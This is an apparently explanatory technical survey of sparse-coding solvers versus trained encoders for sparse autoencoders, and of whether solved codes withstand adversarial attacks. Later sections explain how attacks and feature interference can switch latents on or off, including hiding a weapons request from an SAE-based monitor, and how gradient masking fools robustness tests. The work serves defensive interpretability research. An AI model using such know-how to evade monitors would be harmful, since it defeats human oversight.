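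The theorem proves that a gap exists, but not that it is large. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is about recovering every possible code exactly, whereas earlier theorems show that a ReLU encoder can recover most codes drawn at random if its weights start close to the true dictionary. The proof also relies on the latents' values, and an encoder may get these slightly wrong but still find the right support.

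Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, note that recovery in one pass is guaranteed only if the dictionary's coherence is small enough. A short calculation shows how small. Let μ be the coherence, k the number of active latents, and a and b the strengths of the weakest and the strongest. If the encoder's rows equal the columns, every active latent scores at least a − (k − 1)μb and every inactive one at most kμb. The encoder therefore ranks all active latents first whenever

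(2k − 1)μ < a/b

With 4,096 columns in 512 dimensions, μ is at least 0.041, so the condition can hold for at most 12 equally strong latents, and for fewer if their strengths differ. For orthogonal matching pursuit, one of the algorithms below, the standard condition is (2k − 1)μ < 1, which does not depend on the latents' strengths. In theory, then, solving for the code has the clearest advantage over predicting it when a weak concept occurs with a strong one.

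### Iterative shrinkage

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, ISTA, solves the Lasso by repeating one update:

z ← max(0, z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) − ηλ)

Each ISTA step reconstructs the activation from the current code and subtracts the reconstruction from x to get the residual. It then computes the residual's dot product with every column of D, adds η times each dot product to the corresponding latent, subtracts ηλ from every latent, and sets negative values to zero. If η is at most 1/σ₁(D)², the Lasso objective never increases between steps. Starting from a code of zeros, the first step gives max(0, ηDᵀx − ηλ), which is the output of a ReLU encoder with rows ηdᵢ and biases −ηλ. An ordinary SAE encoder therefore resembles one step of ISTA with trained weights.

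For the three-column dictionary, η can be 0.5. The first step gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.40). Each further step lowers the first two latents by 0.015 and raises the third by 0.021, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged but reduces the penalty. At step 19 the first two latents reach zero, and the third then approaches 0.8.

FISTA is a faster form of ISTA that adds momentum by applying the same update to a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change. The bound on its remaining error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps, whereas ISTA's is inversely proportional to the number of steps. In the example, FISTA switches off the first two latents at step 10.

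Both algorithms can be slow when columns nearly coincide. Take the earlier pair with cosine similarity 0.99, and let x equal the first column and λ = 0.1. ISTA then needs more than 450 steps to set the second latent to zero. After 100 steps the code is still (0.65, 0.25), although the exact solution is (0.90, 0). A solver that stops early can therefore leave the second latent active, which is the same error an encoder can make.

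In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed LISTA as a way to use fewer ISTA steps. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) explains that LISTA turns a fixed number of ISTA steps into the layers of a network and trains the weights. This is still amortized inference, but the encoder is deep enough to subtract the part of the input that other latents account for.

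### The locally competitive algorithm

The locally competitive algorithm, LCA, also solves the Lasso, but keeps an internal state uᵢ for each latent. The latent's value is zᵢ = max(0, uᵢ − λ), and the update is

uᵢ ← uᵢ + η(dᵢ·x − uᵢ − Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all latents j other than i. The dot product dᵢ·x drives the state up. Each active latent pushes down the states of latents whose columns overlap with its own, in proportion to the overlap and to its own value, while inactive latents have no effect on the rest.

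In the three-column example, the third state settles at 1, so the third latent is 0.8. The first state settles at 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.8 = 0.14, where the subtracted term is the suppression from the third latent. This is below the threshold of 0.2, so the first latent stays off, as in the Lasso code.

### Matching pursuit and gradient pursuit

Matching pursuit sets no penalty λ. It looks for a code with a chosen number k of active latents and picks them one at a time:

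1. Start with the whole activation as the residual.
2. Find the column with the largest dot product with the residual.
3. Add this dot product to the latent's value and subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat until k steps are complete.

Each step lowers the squared length of the residual by the square of the chosen dot product, so the error can never rise. The algorithm needs only one step for x = d₃ and for the pair of near-duplicate columns, because the first column it picks is the right one and leaves a residual of zero.

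Matching pursuit never corrects a value it has already set. Suppose x = (1, 0.5) in the three-column example. The dot products are 1, 0.5 and 1.06, so the algorithm picks the third latent and sets it to 1.06, which leaves a residual of (0.25, −0.25). It then sets the first latent to 0.25, which leaves an error of length 0.25. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all chosen latents by least squares after each pick, so it finds the code (0.5, 0, 0.71), which reconstructs x exactly.

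Gradient pursuit approximates this refitting. It moves the values of the chosen latents along the gradient of the error, by the distance that reduces the error most. The gradient consists of dot products that the algorithm has already computed to choose the next latent. In this example, one step would lower the third latent from 1.06 to 0.88, about halfway to its refitted value. The GDM Mech Interp Team, a research group at Google DeepMind, recommended the method in a 2024 progress update because exact least-squares refitting runs poorly on GPUs and similar chips.

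Pursuit methods approximate the best code with k active latents, not the Lasso code, so the encoder gap does not certify their output. They can also choose badly, because the first pick depends on the whole activation and may be a column that lies between two true concepts. For x = d₁ + d₂, the first pick is d₃. In two dimensions this isn't really a mistake, since x also equals 1.41d₃ and no method could tell the two explanations apart. In higher dimensions, a greedy choice can be wrong even when the correct code is unique.

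### Replacing the encoder after training

Researchers can replace the encoder of a trained SAE with a solver, which they call inference-time optimization, or they can use the solver during training, which also affects the learned dictionary. Replacing the encoder after training leaves the dictionary unchanged, so any improvement must come from better inference.

The GDM Mech Interp Team tested replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit in SAEs for a one-layer language model. At a given L0, gradient pursuit recovered significantly more of the language model's loss than the trained encoders did. It did very poorly with a random dictionary of the same size, so the solver cannot make up for a bad dictionary. The best dictionary came from an SAE trained with an L0 of 99, and it remained the best even when gradient pursuit used far fewer latents. The team suggested training SAEs with more active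 latents than seem ideal for interpretation and reducing the number afterwards.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same method in their gated SAE paper to test whether gating improves the dictionary or only the encoder. When gradient pursuit replaced both encoders, the best gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best ordinary one. The gap between encoder and solver was much smaller for the gated SAE, so much of gating's benefit appears to come from better inference. Correcting the shrinkage of an ordinary SAE's latents did not close its gap, which suggests that its encoder also picks worse latents. Gradient pursuit is approximate, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger.

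Mendoza-Smith compared orthogonal matching pursuit with the trained encoders on two larger models, keeping the dictionaries fixed. Orthogonal matching pursuit raised the share of loss recovered by 0.073 for Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.118 for Llama-3.2-1B.

Comparisons at equal L0 tend to favour solvers. An encoder often leaves many latents slightly above zero, which raises L0 but hardly improves the reconstruction. Gradient pursuit rarely does this, because it stops after a set number of latents and usually gives each one a substantial value. Dropping the encoder's weakest latents might therefore be a simpler way to get part of the improvement.

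Changing the solver can also change what a latent responds to, even if its column stays the same. The GDM Mech Interp Team compared the values that gradient pursuit and the encoder gave for one interpretable latent. The values agreed closely when the latent was strongly active, but hardly correlated when it was weakly active. The team inspected a few latents by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, but advised against routinely replacing encoders without a more detailed study. Existing labels for the encoder's latents would need to be checked, especially for weak activity.

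### Learning the dictionary with a better encoder

O'Neill and colleagues compared the two uses of a solver on synthetic data, where the true codes are known. Their main experiments used 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They measured success by the correlation between true and recovered latents.

When the methods were given the true dictionary, a solver that started from the SAE's code had the highest correlation. An encoder with an added hidden layer came second, nearly 10% above the ordinary encoder. When each method also had to learn the dictionary, full sparse coding, which uses a solver throughout training, recovered the latents over 10% better than the others. Replacing the encoder only after training helped little in that setting, presumably because the SAE had already learned a worse dictionary. Sparse coding's advantage was largest where recovery should be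 possible according to compressed-sensing theory, and smaller when some concepts were much more common than others.

These tests are far smaller than a real SAE. In a larger test, with 1,000 concepts in 200 dimensions and 20 active at a time, encoders with a hidden layer beat the ordinary encoder by a slightly wider margin, but that test did not include a solver.

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens. One had an ordinary ReLU encoder, one had an encoder with a hidden layer of 8,448 units, and one used LCA with 100 steps per batch. They scored the interpretability of 500 random latents from each dictionary by fuzzing, in which a judge model checks whether marked tokens match a description of the latent.

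| Method | Normalized squared error | L0 | Dead latents | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Two-layer encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 0.070 | about 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The two-layer encoder reconstructed better than the ordinary SAE with fewer active latents, and its latents scored far higher. The rank argument does not apply to it, because its hidden layer is nonlinear and much wider than the activation. These results are evidence against the belief that only a simple encoder gives interpretable latents.

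The result for LCA is harder to interpret. It had the highest error but used about half as many latents, so the comparison doesn't show which method would perform best at equal L0. Its L0 also depends on a chosen cutoff, because none of its latents was exactly zero and O'Neill and colleagues counted only values above 0.00001. Their version took gradient steps, whereas the thresholding version described above would give exact zeros. They say that they had not optimized LCA for this scale and that its low interpretability score probably reflects poor training.

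They list other limitations. They did not compare against TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, and their inference-time optimization did not use matching pursuit, which might have done better. The interpretability test used only each latent's ten strongest activations to write the description, so it provides little evidence about weak activations. They also had no explanation for the two-layer encoder's lead. Part of that lead may be an artefact of the mark-counting shortcut Chen found in fuzzing.

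### The matching pursuit SAE

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) and its companion paper by Costa and colleagues build matching pursuit into the SAE. The resulting MP-SAE has no separate encoder, so it has about half as many parameters as an ordinary SAE of the same width. It encodes an input by running k steps of matching pursuit with its own dictionary, and training adjusts the dictionary's columns to reduce the remaining error.

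In their main experiments, Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from four image models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT), using 25 times as many latents as activation dimensions. At equal sparsity, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs on all four models. On handwritten digits, with ten active latents, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of ordinary SAEs levelled off.

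Users can also change k after training. More steps never increase the error, whereas a TopK SAE may get worse with more latents than it used in training, because its decoder is specialized for combinations of exactly that number.

Along with this improvement, MP-SAE's dictionary columns overlapped more than those of ordinary SAEs, although the columns it selected for any one input overlapped less. An encoder that scores latents separately needs well-spread columns to avoid interference, so training spreads them out. Matching pursuit removes each chosen column's contribution before picking the next, so the columns don't need to be as spread out. This helps with concepts that overlap. In a synthetic hierarchy of 20 concepts, only MP-SAE recovered both the similarities between related concepts and the separation between levels, though it too failed when related concepts overlapped strongly.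 But more overlap between columns also weakens the guarantees for sparse codes, and whether solved codes withstand attacks better is a separate question. *From Flat to Hierarchical* warns that a greedy algorithm may be brittle under extreme noise.

In a larger synthetic test, MP-SAEs reconstructed activations well without learning the true concepts. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among the concepts, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. Because the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were concepts, much of each activation came from concepts they couldn't represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit uses chance overlaps with this remainder to lower the error. They note that MP-SAEs also reconstruct well on real language models but score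 poorly on SAEBench. These results support the wider objection that a strong encoder may find features the model does not use.

A single correction step may be a better compromise. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude, working largely on its own, adapted LISTA to improve SAEs on the same synthetic benchmark. The resulting SAE first computes an ordinary code and subtracts the reconstruction from the activation. It then encodes the residual, adds 0.3 times the result to the original scores and selects the active latents again. Together with four other changes, this raised the F1 score for detecting the true concepts from 0.88 to 0.97, the level of a classifier trained on the correct answers. With more than three correction steps, explained variance rose but the latents no longer matched the concepts well. The method is unproven on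 language models, where a weight of 0.3 seemed to break the SAE and the effect of smaller weights was hard to distinguish from noise.

### Compute for k steps

For an SAE with 16,384 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, one encoder pass multiplies the activation by a matrix with 38 million entries. An ISTA step multiplies by the dictionary to reconstruct the activation, then by its transpose to compare the residual with each latent's direction. The first product takes little compute if the program skips inactive latents, so a step takes between one and two times the compute of an encoder pass. A hundred steps take 4 to 8 billion multiplications. The language model uses about 2.6 billion per token, so solving for the codes at one layer would take more compute than running the whole model.

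Matching pursuit with k = 64 needs about 2.4 billion multiplications if it rescores every column at each step. A table of the dot products between all pairs of columns greatly reduces this number. After the algorithm picks latent j with value a, the score of every latent i falls by a(dᵢ·dⱼ), which takes 16,384 multiplications instead of 38 million. All 64 steps then add only about 3% to the multiplications of the first pass. The table has 268 million entries and takes up half a gigabyte at two bytes each. For an SAE with a million latents, it would take up two terabytes. Such a table is also of little use in training, because every update changes the dictionary.

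Although the steps involve little arithmetic, they have to run one after another, which uses a GPU inefficiently. Mendoza-Smith measured about 13,000 tokens per second for orthogonal matching pursuit on one GPU, compared with 1.8 million for the trained encoder. At these speeds, a billion tokens would take 21 hours with matching pursuit and nine minutes with the encoder. The slower speed is a serious obstacle to labelling millions of latents from a large corpus, but not to auditing a few thousand suspicious passages.

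Training with a solver multiplies the compute for every batch, though training may not need the full number of steps. In synthetic tests, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used between 1 and 10 inference steps during training and 200 afterwards. Starting the solver from an encoder's prediction can also save steps, especially for the Lasso, whose solution, when unique, does not depend on the starting point. If the solver runs to convergence, an error in the encoder's prediction would then add steps instead of ending up in the code.

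## Whether solved codes withstand attacks better

Solving for each code takes far more compute than predicting it with an encoder, so using a solver for robustness requires a reason to expect more stable codes. The argument for expecting them is partly right at each step, but its conclusion doesn't follow. The argument is that an encoder's codes are fragile because active concepts interfere with the scores of other latents, and that solved codes should be more stable because a solver removes this interference by subtracting what the active latents explain.

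### How much fragility interference causes

Interference does bring latents closer to their thresholds. Suppose again that 64 of 4,096 concepts are present at strength 1 in 512 dimensions. Without interference, every active latent would score 1 and every inactive one 0, so with a threshold of 0.5 and encoder rows of length one, flipping any latent would take a push of length at least 0.5. Interference spreads the scores in both groups with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so wherever the threshold is set, some latents score so close to it that a tiny push flips them.

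But interference doesn't necessarily make a code fragile, since an encoder can return a wrong code that barely changes under a perturbation. If the encoder's rows have length one, no score can change by more than the length of the perturbation, however much interference there is. Solving also doesn't change how the language model itself responds to an edit, because a solver receives the same shifted activation as an encoder.

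Subtracting the interference can make a latent more sensitive. As long as the same latents stay active, a perturbation δ changes the Lasso's value for latent i by gᵢ·δ, where gᵢ is the shortest vector whose dot product is 1 with the latent's own column and 0 with every other active column. Since the column has length one, gᵢ has length at least one, and it is longer whenever the column overlaps with other active columns. The latent's worst-case response to a perturbation of a given size is therefore at least as large under the Lasso as in an encoder that uses the dictionary's columns as its rows. If two active columns have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the response is about seven times as large. A trained encoder may have longer rows, which would reduce or eliminate its advantage over the Lasso.

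The earlier dictionary with columns d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.71, 0.71) shows both effects, with λ = 0.2. When only the third concept is present, the simple encoder wrongly sets the first latent to 0.51, while the Lasso keeps it off, although a push of length 0.08 is enough to switch it on. When only the first concept is present, both methods set the first latent to 0.8. Switching it off takes a push of 0.80 against the encoder but only 0.62 against the Lasso, because the attacker can push towards d₃ until the third latent explains the activation better.

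### Steep slopes and jumps

If every activation has exactly one optimal Lasso code, that code varies continuously with the activation. Sulam and colleagues note that the solution is unique under mild assumptions. Chaudhry and colleagues call the Lasso's map from activations to codes discontinuous, but it can jump only where several codes are equally good, for example when two columns are identical. Elsewhere it can still be so steep that the difference from a jump hardly matters. For the pair of columns with cosine similarity 0.99 and λ = 0.1, as the activation moves from one column to the other, the code passes gradually from (0.90, 0) through (0.45, 0.45) to (0, 0.90), moving nine times as far as the activation.

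Matching pursuit does jump, because it first picks whichever column has the largest dot product with the activation. Halfway between those two columns, both dot products are 0.995. After two steps the code is (0.995, 0.01) on one side of the midpoint and (0.01, 0.995) on the other, so an arbitrarily small push can swap the two concepts. A TopK encoder also jumps, but only where latents tie at the cutoff, so a small push usually doesn't make its strongest latents jump. In matching pursuit a tie can affect the first pick, which usually sets the largest value and changes the residual for all later picks. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that the algorithm also can't drop a wrong pick. It never corrects the values it has set either, so it removes only part of the interference.

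Even the Lasso leaves some latents near the boundary between active and inactive. Its penalty leaves part of the activation unexplained, and this residual overlaps with the inactive columns. In the example with 64 random columns active, a rough calculation shows that about sixteen inactive columns would overlap with the residual by more than λ if only the correct latents were active. The Lasso must therefore activate some false latents. Lowering λ shrinks their values, but it also shrinks the margin by which the remaining latents stay inactive.

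### Unfamiliar combinations of concepts

How well a solver removes interference depends on its dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that with a million concepts, 100 of them active, nonlinear methods can recover the concepts from about 920 dimensions, while linear methods need about 20,000. Typical language models have activations of about 4,096 dimensions, which in principle is enough for nonlinear methods but not for linear ones.

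The test used artificial activations generated from known concepts and a random dictionary, with certain combinations of concepts withheld from training. Whenever the first concept was active, the other active concepts came from one half of the list in the training data and from the other half in the test data. The task was to tell from the code whether the first concept's strength exceeded 0.5. A method that had learned to rely on the concepts that usually appeared with the first one would fail.

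FISTA with the true dictionary recovered the concepts accurately. For problems with 50 to 10,000 concepts, the correlation between true and recovered latents was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations of concepts and at least 0.83 on withheld ones. A classifier that used these codes was about 97% accurate on the withheld combinations. SAEs did much worse. With 5,000 concepts, ten of them active, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents, of which about 1% were correct, and a TopK SAE activated about ten, of which 3% were correct.

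The next experiment replaced the SAEs' encoders with FISTA and kept their dictionaries. The correlation remained at about 0.15 to 0.4, whether FISTA started from zero or from the encoder's code. Dictionaries trained with FISTA from the beginning reached 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the SAEs' dictionaries limit the correlation, because many of their columns point in the wrong directions and no solver can correct that.

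Their appendices qualify this conclusion. On small problems, a TopK SAE had a fairly accurate dictionary and reached about 0.87 on withheld combinations. With 5,000 concepts and a better choice of λ, FISTA raised the correlation for some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4. Replacing the encoder can therefore help, though the result was still far below what the true dictionary allowed. Training with FISTA did not fully solve the problem either, since its correlation fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts. It did about as badly on familiar combinations as on withheld ones, which suggests that the dictionary was poor and that new combinations added no further difficulty.

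A more powerful encoder didn't solve the problem in a small example with three concepts. Adding a layer made recovery nearly perfect on combinations from training, but the encoder represented the combination withheld from training as one of those it was trained on.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used FISTA to train dictionaries on real activations, with 2,048 latents for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B. They trained a classifier on each method's codes for eight text datasets and averaged its test accuracy.

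| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Codes from FISTA and its own dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. Its lead on Pythia is small, about the size of the variation between repeated runs on the raw activations. These results show that solved codes are usable at this scale. They don't cover unfamiliar combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text.

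None of these experiments included an attack. A token-level attack resembles the artificial test in one way: inserting "UITableView" into a headline about shop profits combines concepts that seldom occur together. A solver with a good dictionary might handle that input correctly, while an encoder that relies on familiar combinations might encode it incorrectly. But the withheld combinations were drawn at random, and the true dictionary could reproduce them exactly. An attacker looks for the worst case and can also add something that no sparse code reproduces. The experiments also measured whether codes were correct, not how much a small perturbation changed them. The main lesson for someone who already has an SAE is that a solver may help little without a better dictionary.

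### Guarantees for thresholding and basis pursuit

Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018) formalized the argument from interference in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*. They compared two ways of computing a sparse code for a linear classifier. The first, thresholding, is a one-pass encoder whose rows are the dictionary's columns. The second, basis pursuit, is the Lasso. They assumed that the dictionary is known, that every clean input is an exact combination of k of its columns, and that the attacker adds a perturbation of length ε.

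If the dictionary's coherence μ is low enough and the threshold β is suitably chosen, the distance between the thresholding code and the true code is at most

√k (ε + (k − 1)μa + β)

where a is the strength of the strongest concept. For basis pursuit with a penalty of 4ε, no latent is wrong by more than 7.5ε, provided that k is at most (1 + 1/μ)/3. As ε approaches zero, the bound for basis pursuit vanishes, but the bound for thresholding keeps the interference term (k − 1)μa and the threshold. Interference can thus use up part of the classifier's margin before the attacker does anything, so a smaller perturbation can change the predicted class.

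Both bounds measure the distance from the true code, not from the code before the attack. A thresholding latent can't change by more than ε, because its row has length one. The theorems therefore give reason to expect solved codes to be more accurate under attack, but not to change less. Their conditions are also too strict for most SAEs. With 4,096 columns in 512 dimensions, the guarantee for basis pursuit covers at most eight active latents. Sulam and colleagues object that real data are rarely exact sparse combinations, and that this assumption is hard to verify. *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit* (Szeghy, Aslan and colleagues, 2022) extends the stability theorem to penalties that treat latents in groups with different weights.

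Romano and colleagues compared thresholding with basis pursuit on artificial data with four active concepts. With 40 columns in 100 dimensions, which can all be nearly orthogonal, the methods performed about equally well under attack. With 150 columns, the guarantee for thresholding fell to zero and basis pursuit was clearly more robust. Image classifiers built on basis pursuit were also more robust on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

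The image results are weaker evidence than they look. Each classifier learned its own dictionary, so the dictionaries could account for the difference. The attack, FGSM, also takes only a single step based on the gradient at the original image, and that step can easily miss the most harmful direction, particularly in a network that runs several solver steps.

### Competition between latents in image models

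*Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) offers a geometric reason why solved codes might resist attacks. A perturbation at right angles to a ReLU latent's encoder row doesn't change the latent's score, so all inputs with the same score lie on a flat surface, and moving parallel to the row raises the score fastest. In a code computed with LCA, a perturbation at right angles to a latent's column can strengthen competing latents, which suppress the first one and so bend the surface. To raise the latent's value, an attacker has to move the input towards its column, which makes the input look more like the feature the latent represents.

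Paiton and colleagues measured this bending for 100 latents in 600 planes each and found it in nearly all planes relevant to the data. They then compared image classifiers with and without an LCA layer. The attacker changed each image by as much as needed to make the classifier 90% confident in a randomly chosen wrong label. In all but one comparison, the classifier with LCA required a larger change on average. Altered digits also tended to resemble the digit the attacker was aiming for. The benefit was smaller for photographs and for deeper classifiers, as they had predicted.

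This geometry mainly protects against false activation. Competition gives an attacker an extra way to switch a latent off, by strengthening a competing latent, as in the example with d₁ and d₃. The comparison also changed the training as well as the inference method, because the LCA layer learned its dictionary without labels, while the ordinary network learned all its layers from labels.

*LCANets* (2022) put an LCA layer at the front of larger image and video classifiers. According to Teti's slides on *LCANets*, many earlier tests had been too easy because the attackers knew little or nothing about the sparse coding layer and had often computed their attacks on an ordinary network. On a dataset of human action videos, classifiers with LCA resisted attacks well when the attacker could only query them, but were "not very robust" when the attacker could use gradients from the whole network,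 including the LCA layer. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that solving alone gives robustness, though it concerns the final classification and not the codes. Adding an LCA layer did make adversarially trained networks more robust, so the two methods may work well together.

Later work on related networks leaves the question open. *LCANets++* (2023) reports fewer errors on perturbed and attacked audio when several layers of the classifier use LCA. *ConwayNet* (2026) adds competition between neighbouring units to image networks without solving for a sparse code. Square patches 10 pixels wide changed 17.0% of its correct predictions, compared with 21.3% for an ordinary network, but among simple fully connected networks, how the two types compared under noise depended on how long they were trained.

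### Gradient masking

A defence similar to TopK shows how a sparse layer can appear robust when it isn't. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replaced the ReLU in image classifiers with a function that keeps only the k largest values in each layer. They chose this function because its output jumps, which "purposely invalidates" the network's gradient at a dense set of inputs. Their classifiers withstood gradient-based attacks better than ordinary ones in every test.

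*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that in a k-winners-take-all network, small changes to the input drastically alter which units are active and cause large jumps in the predictions. The slope at one input is therefore a poor guide to the output a short distance away, and a gradient-based attack fails to find harmful inputs even though they exist. The defence made the network's internal codes less stable while making the classifier look more robust.

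Attackers can get around this. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that the adaptive attack on k-winners-take-all broke the defence by taking 400 gradient steps and using averaging to estimate the gradient. Averaging works because it doesn't rely on the slope at one point. A staircase is flat almost everywhere, but comparing the heights of many nearby points shows which way it rises.

SAEs with TopK or matching pursuit have similar jumps, so an attack that follows plain gradients may fail even if the SAE is not robust. LCA and FISTA codes are continuous when the solution is unique, but the attacker still has to compute gradients through many solver steps. An attack that skips all or most of those steps can also fail against an SAE that is not robust.

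### A fair test for solved codes

None of the experiments above attacked the solved codes of a language model's activations. Such a test would need to give the attacker full knowledge of the solver. The attacker could then treat the solver's steps as layers of a network and compute the gradient through all of them, though this takes a lot of memory for a hundred steps.

For exact Lasso codes there is a simpler way, because the vectors gᵢ already give the gradient of every active latent. An inactive latent has no gradient, but the attacker can try to reduce its slack instead. The best direction is pᵢ, the part of its column that the active columns can't reproduce. With r for the residual, the shortest push that switches the latent on has length

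(λ − dᵢ·r) / ‖pᵢ‖

as long as no other latent switches first. When only the third concept is present in the earlier example, the first latent has a slack of 0.059 and ‖p₁‖ is 0.71, which gives the distance of 0.08 mentioned before. This is the Lasso's counterpart of an encoder's flip distance. Researchers could compare the two on an existing dictionary before running any attack.

Attacking matching pursuit requires a different approach because the choice of a column has no useful gradient. The attacker can average over nearby activations or use a gradient-free search, trying many perturbations and keeping the most damaging ones. The token search by Li and colleagues already tests a sample of candidates, so an attacker could run the solver on each one.

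The encoder and the solver should use the same dictionary, L0 and budget, and each should face attacks designed against it. Testing the solver on attacks made for the encoder would repeat the mistake of the early sparse coding tests. Adding the perturbation directly to the activation would keep the language model's response out of the comparison. Tests on artificial data could also measure the distance from the true code, since a code can stay the same under attack and still be wrong.

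The solver also has to run until its code stops changing. If it starts from the clean code and stops after a few steps, it will return nearly the same code for the attacked activation, which would look like stability. Running more steps would expose this. Other checks can reveal a weak attack. A sound attack's success rate should approach 100% as the budget grows, and it shouldn't fall when the attack takes more steps. If a search without gradients does more damage than a gradient attack with the same budget, the gradients are probably masked.

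## Whether robust latents still describe the model

A code can stay the same under every attack and still mislead someone about what the model is doing. An attack that causes errors in an encoder may cause similar errors in the model's later layers. In that case, a latent unaffected by the attack describes the text correctly but not the model's computation. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat recovering the right concepts and identifying the computations a model uses as distinct achievements, each needing its own evidence.

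### When interference misleads the model

Later layers don't receive a list of concepts. In the simplest picture, they detect a concept much as an encoder does, by taking the dot product of the activation with a direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write this reading for concept j as

vⱼ·x = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

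where aⱼ is the strength of concept j, vⱼ is its direction, and the sum runs over all other concepts. The sum is the interference, which an attacker can make unusually large by combining concepts in ways that ordinary data never do.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer detects requests about weapons and switches on when its reading exceeds 0.5. An attacker writes a text that contains twenty harmless concepts, each at strength 0.3 and with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the weapons direction. The interference is 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6, so the neuron switches on although nothing in the text concerns weapons. A perfectly accurate code would contain the twenty harmless latents and leave the weapons latent off. An ordinary encoder with the neuron's direction and threshold would switch the weapons latent on, which correctly describes the neuron's behavior even though the text isn't about weapons.

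Stevinson and colleagues demonstrated this kind of error in small networks with more classes to distinguish than dimensions. They used the class directions to calculate which change to the input should do the most harm. A gradient search found changes that pointed almost the same way, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The correct class had not changed, so interference had caused the error in the network's own readout. Attacks on image classifiers had the structure that the theory predicts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* adds that such errors can accumulate, because a concept falsely detected in one layer becomes an input to the next. Neither paper tested language models.

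### Why users may still want robust latents

Many users want to know what the text contains, and the accurate code is better for them. A latent's fragility also doesn't show that it describes the model's computation. In the one-token attacks by Li and colleagues, most of the strongest latents changed, but the models' summaries rarely showed a trace of the inserted token. A latent describes neither the text's meaning nor the model's behaviour if an attacker can set it at will without changing either.

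Models also filter out some interference themselves, since a neuron's negative bias keeps it off when its input is small. A latent that responds to interference the model suppresses is less faithful than one that ignores it. Olah (2025) makes a related point about transcoders in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note he calls very preliminary. Suppose ten neurons jointly represent an active concept and each also helps to represent others. The layer responds strongly to changes in the active concept and weakly to changes in nine other directions. Olah considers the weak responses an artefact of superposition that a transcoder need not reproduce. This is reasonable for ordinary text, but an attacker can combine many weak responses to produce a significant effect.

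An accurate code also preserves the information needed to detect the model's mistake. In the weapons example, the twenty latents and their dictionary columns reproduce the activation, whose dot product with the weapons direction is 0.6. An analyst can therefore calculate the neuron's input and trace it to the twenty concepts, which explains more than an active weapons latent would. The calculation can fail if the SAE became robust by discarding part of the activation, because that part may contain the interference.

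### Monitoring inputs and explaining behaviour

Suppose a company uses the weapons latent in a monitor that flags users who ask about weapons, and its engineers also use the latent to investigate why the model refused or answered a request. The table shows the state the latent must be in for each use.

| Does the text ask about weapons? | Do later layers treat it as a weapons request? | Latent for the monitor | Latent for the engineers |
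|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | On | On |
| Yes | No, because an attack hides it | On | Off |
| No | Yes, because of interference | Off | On |
| No | No | Off | Off |

The monitor needs a latent that changes only with the meaning of the request, but the engineers need one that changes only with the model's treatment of it. No single latent can meet both needs once an attack has misled the model. The company could run two encoders and treat a disagreement between them as a warning, though this appears to be untested.

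Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, offer a starting point for the engineers' encoder. They insert the SAE's reconstruction into the language model and train the SAE to preserve the model's predictions instead of the activation. On GPT-2 Small, this SAE needed about 28 active latents to preserve the predictions as well as an ordinary SAE did with 69. But it reproduced the activations of later layers much worse, so the model may have reached the same predictions through different computations. Adding a penalty on errors in later layers largely fixed this, with about 37 active latents. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE. A robust version could train the code to stay the same under a perturbation only if the later layers' activations also stay the same.

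### How powerful the encoder should be

Solved inference and deeper encoders can separate concepts that a one-layer encoder confuses, but the model may be unable to separate them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) raised this concern in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where they chose a simple encoder over the iterative methods they had tried. They did so partly for scale, since they trained on 8 billion activations, and partly because iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover concepts that the model itself can't access. Exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, so the model is certainly not doing it, whereas a one-layer encoder closely resembles a language model's feed-forward layers.

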